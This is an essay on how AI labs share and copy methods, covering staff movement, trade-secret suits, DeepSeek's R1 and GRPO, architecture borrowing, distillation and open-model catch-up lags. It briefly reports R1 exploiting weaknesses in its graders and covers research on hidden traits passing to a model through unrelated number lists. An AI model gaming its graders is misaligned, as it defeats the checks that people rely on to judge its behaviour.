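| Mistral | 2023 | Arthur Mensch (DeepMind); Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix (Meta) |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever (Google, then OpenAI) |
| Thinking Machines | 2024–25 | Mira Murati, John Schulman, Lilian Weng and Barret Zoph (OpenAI) |
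| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | David Silver (DeepMind) |

Anthropic is the clearest case of researchers taking a method they invented to a new lab. At OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues had worked out formulas for how a language model improves as its size, data and compute increase. Fletcher and Khan describe this work as the foundation of Anthropic's strategy, so both labs were planning with the same formulas. But OpenAI had published them in January 2020, about a year before Anthropic began, so every other lab could use them too. Unlike people who had only read the paper, Anthropic's founders had experience training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and one of them, Brown, had been the lead author of the GPT-3 paper.

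xAI is their example on the other side. Babuschkin had worked on reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Fletcher and Khan say that xAI never applied this experience systematically to its models. I would expect outsiders to find that hard to judge, and xAI itself later claimed in court to be ahead of OpenAI in reinforcement learning.

Shared past employers explain why the founders of these labs started with similar skills, but how far their labs' methods have since diverged has to be judged from evidence about the methods. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with it about safety, so they took its know-how but also had a reason to do some things differently. Mistral's founders came from the European offices of DeepMind and Meta, and they put more emphasis on efficiency and on releasing model weights.

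People also move back from new labs to older ones. Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines in July 2025. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta later that year. In January 2026, Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that at least two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI. Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and Axios cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI.

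Kahn and Goldman suggest that researchers return to established labs because those labs can pay more in cash, have shares that look safer, and have more chips. A former OpenAI researcher also told them that unclear product plans had frustrated some staff. These pressures limit how much variety new labs can add, because a team that leaves to try something different may return to its old employer before it has much to show. OpenAI also gets back people who have spent a year or so working on other problems and may have learnt something there.

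### What the law allows

Many frontier labs are based in California, where the law makes it very easy to change employers. It voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from working for a rival after leaving. Courts elsewhere in the United States sometimes stop a move on the theory that the employee couldn't help using the old employer's secrets in a similar job. California's courts reject this "inevitable disclosure" theory because it would in effect restore non-competes. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a company suing for misappropriation in California must show that the other side acquired, disclosed or used a trade secret, not merely that it possessed one.

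British law makes it harder to change employers. Courts there will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Employers can also put staff on "garden leave", which means paying them to stay away from work during their notice period. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain, and paying them during that time. Rivals released their own reasoning models within about six months of OpenAI's o1, so a researcher who knew about such a method and sat out a year could find that the new employer already had it.

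xAI's case against OpenAI tested the Californian rules. Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, and xAI alleged that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, but allowed xAI to try again. xAI had described what its former employees did, and Lin found that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026).

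In its second attempt, xAI focused on a presentation that one of its engineers had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI lagged in the reinforcement-learning techniques he understood and wanted to learn xAI's secrets (The Next Web, 2026). Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time for good. She considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring, and reasoned that if they counted as encouraging theft, any employer who asked them could be sued (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

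Lin ruled on xAI's allegations before either side had to produce evidence, so she didn't decide whether any know-how had moved. Her reasoning does show how much can move lawfully. The engineer never worked at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer after xAI obtained a court order against him, but he had already talked to OpenAI about his work. A lab that interviews twenty of a rival's researchers will probably get some idea of the rival's priorities, even if it hires none of them and nobody reveals a secret.

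Apple's case against OpenAI has gone further, though it concerns hardware. Apple sued in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of extracting secrets about product design, manufacturing and suppliers from former Apple employees. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of people from a rival is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if it were using documents they had taken. OpenAI replied in *apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it does "not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets".

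At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. He was less keen on Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". OpenAI was still asking him to dismiss the case. It also alleged that someone who had gone from Apple to OpenAI and back had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

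Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reported that OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices. On 28 October, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had to tell Apple more about its recruiting and its employees' use of devices and tools. The case had not come to trial. Even a clear win for Apple would provide little evidence about whether researchers take model-training methods to new employers, since a plan for a speaker or a list of suppliers isn't a training method.

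A lab that suspected a rival of using its training methods would have trouble proving it. In older cases, courts could look at the product. One judge let a software company's claim proceed because the rival's program had the same odd bugs. Another judge gave weight to how soon a self-driving car start-up had shown advanced abilities, only ten weeks after a key employee left a competitor. The start-up had also put its radar in the same unusual place as the competitor's, which the judge counted as well. Beck Reed Riden points out that such clues are hard to find in AI, where every lab keeps releasing new abilities and nobody can easily trace an ability to a particular piece of code.

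The law strictly limits the files researchers can take to a new employer, but largely lets them use the judgement they developed at the old one. If researchers mostly obey it, labs that exchange a lot of staff should end up with similar research plans and similar ideas about what doesn't work, but with different code. Similar plans could still lead the labs to overlook the same problems.

### Whether movement makes labs alike

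Some of the best-known researchers to change employers can't have brought the methods they are best known for, because their new employers already used those methods. OpenAI was already training transformers in 2018, eight years before it hired Shazeer. Schulman, who led much of OpenAI's work on training models with human feedback, joined Anthropic in 2024, two years after Anthropic published its own work on the technique. Both may have brought plenty of newer knowledge, but papers had already spread the basic methods.

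Movement between labs can even make them less alike, if researchers choose employers who share their views. Suppose two labs have 100 researchers each, and in both labs half want to test models for longer and half want to release them sooner. If 30 who want longer testing move from the first lab to the second, and 30 who want earlier release move the other way, the first lab ends up with 20 researchers who want longer testing and the second with 80. If the labs then exchanged 30 researchers each at random, those numbers would become 38 and 62 on average. Both exchanges involve 60 moves, but the first makes the labs less alike and the second makes them more alike, so a count of moves alone can't show whether labs are converging.

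Some evidence suggests that researchers move to labs that share their priorities or preferred methods. Fletcher and Khan found that researchers who cared most about safety tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies, while more commercially minded people stayed or came back. Axios reports that top researchers want, among other things, the freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. Some people at DeepMind think the focus on Gemini is crowding out open-ended science, and Zeki's founder told Nolan that more of the research-minded staff are leaving to start companies and taking friends along. Their departure leaves DeepMind with fewer people to argue for another approach, though the field may gain a lab that tries one. DeepMind tightened its publishing rules to keep knowledge inside the company, but the rules may have helped spread it by encouraging some of these researchers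 to leave.

Researchers don't sort neatly into labs whose approach they prefer. Weng used to lead safety research at OpenAI and is reportedly going back there. Money and chips also draw people to labs whose approach they may not prefer. But because some sorting does occur, even a large number of moves between labs can't show on its own that the labs' methods are converging.

I think this movement probably affects speed and small choices most. A recruit who knows that something works, and roughly how, can save a lab months, even if the lab would eventually have worked it out itself. Recruits may also settle questions by habit when nobody thinks them worth testing, such as how to schedule a run or which warning signs to watch. Neither effect would explain why nearly every lab uses a transformer, but shared habits could give labs the same weaknesses without anyone choosing them.

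### What data would decide it

A proper test would need two sets of records, one of who moved and one of how each lab's methods changed. With both, a researcher could estimate

*S*(*i*, *j*, *t*) = *a*(*i*, *j*) + *b*(*t*) + β*M*(*i*, *j*, *t* − 1) + error.

Here *S* is how similar the methods of labs *i* and *j* are in year *t*, and *M* is the share of their staff who moved between them the year before. *a* accounts for pairs that have always been alike, and *b* for anything that affects all labs in the same year, such as an important paper. If β is above zero, pairs of labs that exchange more people become more alike than other pairs. The best measure of *S* would compare arbitrary choices that don't affect performance.

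Labs often hire for changes they have already planned, so one check is whether a lab's methods start to resemble those of its recruits' former employer before the recruits arrive. A better check is to study people who didn't choose when to move, such as the roughly 600 people Meta laid off from its AI division in October 2025. Noncompete agreements offer another comparison, because British courts can enforce them and Californian courts generally can't. If researchers carry methods with them, labs that hire from DeepMind's Californian offices should adopt its techniques sooner than labs whose London recruits must wait a year before starting.

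Companies such as Zeki can already supply a fair estimate of *M*. Estimating *S* requires records that only the labs have, showing their training runs, including the failed ones, and who proposed each change and when. A lawsuit could force a lab to hand over some of these records, but xAI's lawsuit ended before reaching that stage.

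## How ideas spread through papers, imitation and rivals' models

A lab can learn a great deal from a rival without hiring anyone. Its researchers can read the rival's papers and build their own version of what the papers describe. They can use the rival's product, see that something is possible, and look for their own way to do it. They can also train a model on the product's answers.

What researchers learn from another lab depends on how the idea reaches them. A detailed paper gives them the method itself, often with its settings and any mistakes in it. A product shows them that somebody has reached a certain goal, but they still have to find a method. Training on the answers of a rival's model passes on whatever behaviour the answers contain, but a lab could train on a million of them without learning how the rival built the model. So labs can copy each other heavily and still use quite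 different methods.

One example of learning from a product comes from biology. In late 2020, DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier systems, but described its design only in outline. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, recounts how a small academic team built a rival system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the training compute. DeepMind published the full architecture and training tricks on the same day that RoseTTAFold's paper appeared, so the academics had to work out many of the details themselves.

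### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, is the best-documented case of this kind among the frontier labs. It solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved about 12%.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's jump in performance to large-scale reinforcement learning, which trained the model to write out a "chain of thought" before answering. It reported that accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. It included several examples of o1's reasoning, so readers could see the model correct its mistakes and try another approach when one wasn't working. It didn't describe the algorithm, the practice tasks or the grader.

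In the product itself, OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. Its stated reasons included user experience, the option of monitoring the unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". The programmer Simon Willison found this frustrating because developers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't read (Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Hiding the reasoning also meant that a rival could collect o1's final answers but little of the reasoning behind them.

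Even so, OpenAI had shown its rivals that reinforcement learning on reasoning was worth a large investment and roughly what the result should look like, but not how to produce it. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through branching sequences of steps, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both methods and gave them up.

DeepSeek already had the algorithm it would use to train R1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced it in February, seven months before o1, as a way to train a model on mathematics with fewer computing resources. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek also used it for its general models V2 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. R1 solved 79.8% of the same AIME problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 77.3%.

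*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that preceded the model of that name. The researchers took the pretrained V3 model, skipped the usual stage of training on examples of good answers, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers software could check. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for separating its reasoning from the answer, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. The AIME score of this model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly wrote "wait" and went back over its work.

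The result weakens the suspicion that DeepSeek simply copied o1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement, and R1-Zero had no set of worked examples to imitate. But R1-Zero was trained from V3, and Guo and colleagues note that V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages held many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

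Papers, imitation and rivals' models all contributed to R1. DeepSeek modified an algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017, o1 showed that reasoning was worth the money, and the training data included some answers from OpenAI's models. R1 is not causally independent of OpenAI's work, although its developers had to work out much of the method themselves.

Moonshot announced its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Its researchers used a different algorithm but made some of the same simplifications, such as doing without a grader for each step. Neither lab could have got these from the other's report, since neither had published one yet. Both had seen o1 and read the same earlier papers, so this looks like one of Merton's multiples, which usually have a shared background.

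### How R1's training algorithm works

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The "policy" is the model in training, and "group relative" means training compares each attempt at a question with other attempts at the same question.

Reinforcement learning needs a standard for judging each attempt, because solving a problem that the model nearly always gets wrong should be reinforced more strongly than solving an easy one. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well the model will do. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is hard to make halfway through a long piece of reasoning.

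GRPO replaces the prediction with a sample. For R1-Zero, the model made 16 attempts at each question. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token of the correct attempts somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If 15 of the 16 are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of only about +0.26, and the wrong one has about −3.9. If all 16 earn the same reward, none differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

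Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. One is a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. The other, clipping, removes the incentive to make a good attempt more than 1 + ε times as likely as it was when the model wrote it. PPO users commonly set ε to about 0.2, but DeepSeek set it to 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning after finding that lower values could cut off the learning signal from many tokens.

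GRPO therefore saves memory but requires more attempts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the trainer keeps two copies of the model instead of three networks, but often needs far more attempts per question. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but awkward to use, and it sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. To make R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek started again with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, they trained the model on a broad set of selected answers. They finished with a second round of reinforcement learning in which other models graded helpfulness and safety. They used these graders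 only briefly because the model began to exploit the graders' weaknesses.

### Who used what DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1's weights and several smaller models trained on R1's answers. The R1 paper, which DeepSeek later expanded, describes the rewards, the training stages and many of the settings. Other labs could therefore copy the method as well as the goal.

In spring 2025, Alibaba reported using DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, for its Qwen3 models. In June, the French lab Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model, Magistral, removing the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. DeepSeek's R1 also changed what some companies were willing to release. Epoch AI reports that several Chinese labs followed DeepSeek in opening their weights, and that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models.

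Nobody outside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic knows how much those companies took from R1, because they don't publish their training algorithms in as much detail as the R1 paper does. They could easily have used its methods. Epoch AI points out that labs with a lot of compute can copy labs with little, especially when those labs publish their models, and that the big labs still follow the academic literature. An idea from a Chinese lab's paper could be in every American frontier model without any American company mentioning it in a publication.

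### Architectures from shared parts

Architecture leaves a clearer trail, at least among open-weight models. Three ideas show how the parts travel.

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts splits many of them into separate blocks, called "experts", and a small router chooses a few for each token. This lets a lab give a model far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. Deng (2026), in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*, traces the growth of open models from Mistral's Mixtral, which has about 47 billion parameters and a handful of experts in each layer, to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has nearly 900 experts in each layer. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5%. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of 2.78 trillion, or 3.7%, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from Tencent's technology news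 service (腾讯科技).

The other two ideas reduce the memory or computation that attention needs. As a model reads a long text, it stores numbers for each token and uses them to process later tokens. DeepSeek's latent attention stores a compressed version of these numbers and expands it when needed. Sparse attention keeps the history but uses only a selected part of it for each new token.

| Idea | Early use | Some later uses |
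|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts in large language models | Google, 2017 | Mixtral (December 2023), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), Llama 4 (April 2025), Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | Moonshot's Moonlight (February 2025) and Kimi K2 (July 2025), Mistral Large 3 (December 2025), Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| Sparse attention | OpenAI, 2019; DeepSeek's version, September 2025 | GLM-5 (February 2026), MiniMax M3 (June 2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August 2026) |

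Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention for GLM-5 less than five months after DeepSeek released it. Moonshot had earlier taken about nine months to adopt latent attention, in a small model called Moonlight. Adoption may be speeding up, but two cases are weak evidence, and the dates depend on when each lab happened to start a new model.

The newest models combine parts from several labs. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model. Both use Moonshot's own form of linear attention, which condenses earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary. K3 also uses DeepSeek's latent attention, as well as LatentMoE, a mixture-of-experts variant that Nvidia had described for its Nemotron 3 models. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's linear attention in 34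 of its 45 layers and a sparse attention derived from DeepSeek's in the other 11.

李 recounts that MiniMax changed its mind several times before adopting sparse attention. In late 2023 the company committed to linear attention, which would take up more than 80% of its research and development resources. Zhong Yiran, who led the design, was almost certain it would work, but thought MiniMax's founder saw the odds as about even. A small version with 15 billion parameters came close to matching an ordinary transformer, but larger ones had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts. After about 3,700 training experiments, MiniMax settled on one layer of full attention after every seven layers of linear attention, and released the model in January 2025.

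MiniMax then found that the mixture was also worse at reasoning through many steps, a weakness its original benchmarks had missed. The team could fix this in small experiments but couldn't be sure what else it had missed, so it returned to full attention for its next main model, M2. By 2026, customers were using models as agents whose histories grew with every search and error message, and full attention had become too expensive. MiniMax's M3 uses the company's own version of sparse attention. The company says that when the text is a million tokens long, this cuts the computation per token to about a twentieth of the previous generation's.

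MiniMax abandoned designs that did poorly in its own tests, which supports the view that labs converge because they are solving the same problem. But others were publishing sparse designs at the time, so nobody knows whether MiniMax would have arrived at one independently.

Labs that release open models choose from a common and growing stock of architectural components but combine them differently. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, recalls that in 2022 and 2023 Meta's Llama models were a "clean, smooth stack" of repeated transformer modules, and contrasts them with today's mixtures of many kinds of attention and routing. A hidden weakness in a shared component would still affect several labs at once.

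### The turn to secrecy

The leading American companies used to publish much more. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, architecture and training data out of its report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and one said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper for general use now.

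DeepMind's six-month embargo is longer than DeepSeek needed to respond to o1. Under such an embargo, rivals may build their own version of a new ability before they can read how the original works. They would still reach the same goal, but could end up with different methods because each would have to work out the details itself. The embargo best protects discoveries that rivals can't detect from a product, such as a cheaper way to train an otherwise ordinary model.

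Open-weight labs also withhold some details of how they train their models. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 explains the training recipe but, as 腾讯科技 notes, omits the number and type of chips used in the main pretraining run and the number of training tokens. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

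Companies also change their release policies. Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, by contrast, released the weights of its 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

### Training on a rival's answers

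A lab that can't read how a rival trained its model can still question the model. Distillation, in the strict sense, means training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. The penalty for each token is

−Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *q*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability the teacher gives to token *x*, *q*(*x*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives 60% to "big", 30% to "large" and 10% to "huge", the student learns all three figures at once. A rival usually sees only the word that the teacher printed, and needs many more answers to learn as much. People now use "distillation" for this weaker kind of training too.

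In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it said this broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. It also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method, which frontier labs routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

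Anthropic attributed most of the three companies' exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI assumes at least 10 million exchanges for MiniMax and guesses that each contained 10,000 tokens, for a total of 100 billion tokens. On the same guess, DeepSeek got 1.5 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. MiniMax could have collected enough to improve its post-training considerably, while DeepSeek's share looks more like a supplement.

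Critics, including Elon Musk, replied that Anthropic had also trained on other people's work. In 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where such copying ends and standard industry practice begins. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. In the expanded R1 paper, Guo and colleagues said they hadn't intentionally included answers from OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3's pretraining, and that any such answers in the data had come from ordinary web pages. That statement is about pretraining, so it doesn't address the later use of Claude that Anthropic alleges.

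Epoch AI's essay tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a model with broad abilities several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, it saved several-fold in pretraining compute as measured by GPQA, but more than a hundredfold as measured by MATH, a set of competition problems. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained.

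If Epoch AI is right, distillation narrows the gap between rich and poor labs without closing it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation also doesn't remove the need for research. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying were enough. A lab that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

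### Skills, style and errors

Distillation clearly copies some skills. DeepSeek's smaller models learnt from R1's answers, and Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

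The smallest model's score is 86% of R1's on MATH but only 36% of R1's on the harder AIME. Anyone who tested it only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had acquired.

A model trained on another model's answers picks up its style more easily than its knowledge. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged these models competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had picked up its confident style and little of its factual accuracy. Models trained on R1's outputs did better, partly because they started from stronger models and partly because they could learn from written-out reasoning.

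Some researchers also try to infer which models learnt from which by comparing the words and phrases each one overuses, and draw the results as something like a family tree. Epoch AI mentions one such analysis, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch isn't sure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's data. A similar style doesn't prove that one lab collected another's answers, because models could also sound alike if they were trained on the same web pages.

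A student model can inherit errors too, since training rewards it for reproducing whatever the teacher wrote. Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it often called itself ChatGPT. Independent work seems unlikely to lead to that mistake. Guo and colleagues later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers from OpenAI's models, which would be enough to explain the mistake.

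Fewer errors pass to the student model when someone can check the answers. A lab can compare a rival's mathematical answers with known solutions and discard the wrong ones. It can't easily do this for legal advice or for judgements about which requests are dangerous, so I would expect copied errors to survive in those areas.

A model can pass on traits through text that shows no sign of them. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This worked when both models started from the same or closely matched pretrained networks, and generally failed otherwise. The risk of passing on hidden traits is therefore greatest when a lab distills its own models, or when several companies build on one open-weight model. Rivals that pretrain separately are more likely to copy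 mistakes visible in each other's text than hidden traits.

### Whether catching up has become faster

Most estimates of catch-up time measure the gap between when a closed model first reached a score and when an open-weight model matched it. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026, it put the lag at four months for the period since January. The increase isn't strong evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the two estimates cover different periods and use different scores for some of the same models. Claude Opus 4's score, for example, went from 138 to 143.

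*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a different index, from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, as its score matched one that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

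Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in some specialised areas. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached on cybersecurity tests six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Measure | When | Lag of open-weight models |
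|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch's visual reasoning test | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The trend in the lag depends on the starting point and the tests used. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide recent history into three eras and argue that catch-up time has halved with each. Open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released to developers in March 2023. They took 8.5 months to match the first version of o1, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the start of the era of agents. The pattern rests on only three cases, and the analysts chose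 the models and benchmarks. They also measured a six-month gap for GPT-5.2, which is from the same era as Opus 4.5.

The date when open models caught up with o1 depends on which tests are used. Cloutier and colleagues say it happened in May 2025, when DeepSeek updated R1. On Raschka's index, the original R1 caught up in January, a lag of 130 days. Raschka's other lags at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026.

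*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) jokingly takes its date from extrapolating the shrinking gap between open and frontier models on one popular index to zero. But across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka found that open models were still three months behind.

Overall, catching up seems to take much less time than it did in 2023, but the evidence that it has kept getting faster since 2024 is weak. Cybersecurity may be an exception. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

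None of these figures measures how fast ideas travel. A lab may finish a model long before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within about two weeks of o1's announcement, although Anthropic released its first reasoning model more than five months after that announcement. A lab may also know a method but lack the chips to use it, and a new training run may take three months.

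### Why equal scores don't prove equal methods

When an open model catches up with a closed one, its makers may not have worked out the closed lab's method, because different kinds of training can produce similar results. Three of DeepSeek's own models, trained in quite different ways, scored within about seven points of one another on the AIME problems. R1-Zero, which learnt to reason by reinforcement learning alone, solved 77.9%. R1, which also trained on examples and had other models grade it, solved 79.8%. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters, which imitated R1's answers and had no reinforcement learning of its own, solved 72.6%.

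The differences appear in other tests. On IF-Eval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 83.3%. Cloutier and colleagues found a similar difference in everyday use. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly because benchmarks don't fully reflect real tasks.

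Two models with equal scores also may or may not make the same mistakes. If each fails on 20% of a set of questions, the correlation between their errors can range from −0.25, when they never fail on the same question, to 1, when they fail on exactly the same ones. Using the second model as a backup would cover every failure at −0.25 and none at 1.

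## What shared benchmarks select for

Labs may use different methods, but they have all chosen to pursue the same benchmark scores. They have good reason to, because a benchmark result is one of the few things about a model that customers, investors and recruits can compare before they commit themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Google published results on nineteen benchmarks when it released Gemini 3. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard scores drive AI development and that people cite them when deciding what to fund.

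Researchers at a lab always have more ideas than they have compute to test. An idea that raises benchmark scores in a small trial gets a larger one. When the benefits don't show up on any benchmark, researchers can only argue for the idea, and the compute usually goes to another with measured gains.

A little arithmetic shows what this does. Let *x* be a project's effect on public scores and *y* its effect on something no public test measures, such as whether the model behaves well in rare emergencies. Measure both in standard deviations from the average project. If the two effects have correlation *r* and a roughly linear relationship, projects with score effect *x* have an average *y* of

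*rx*.

With *r* = 0.3, projects that score two standard deviations above average will average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on the other quality, *y*. If *r* = 0, choosing projects by score is expected to do no better on *y* than choosing at random.

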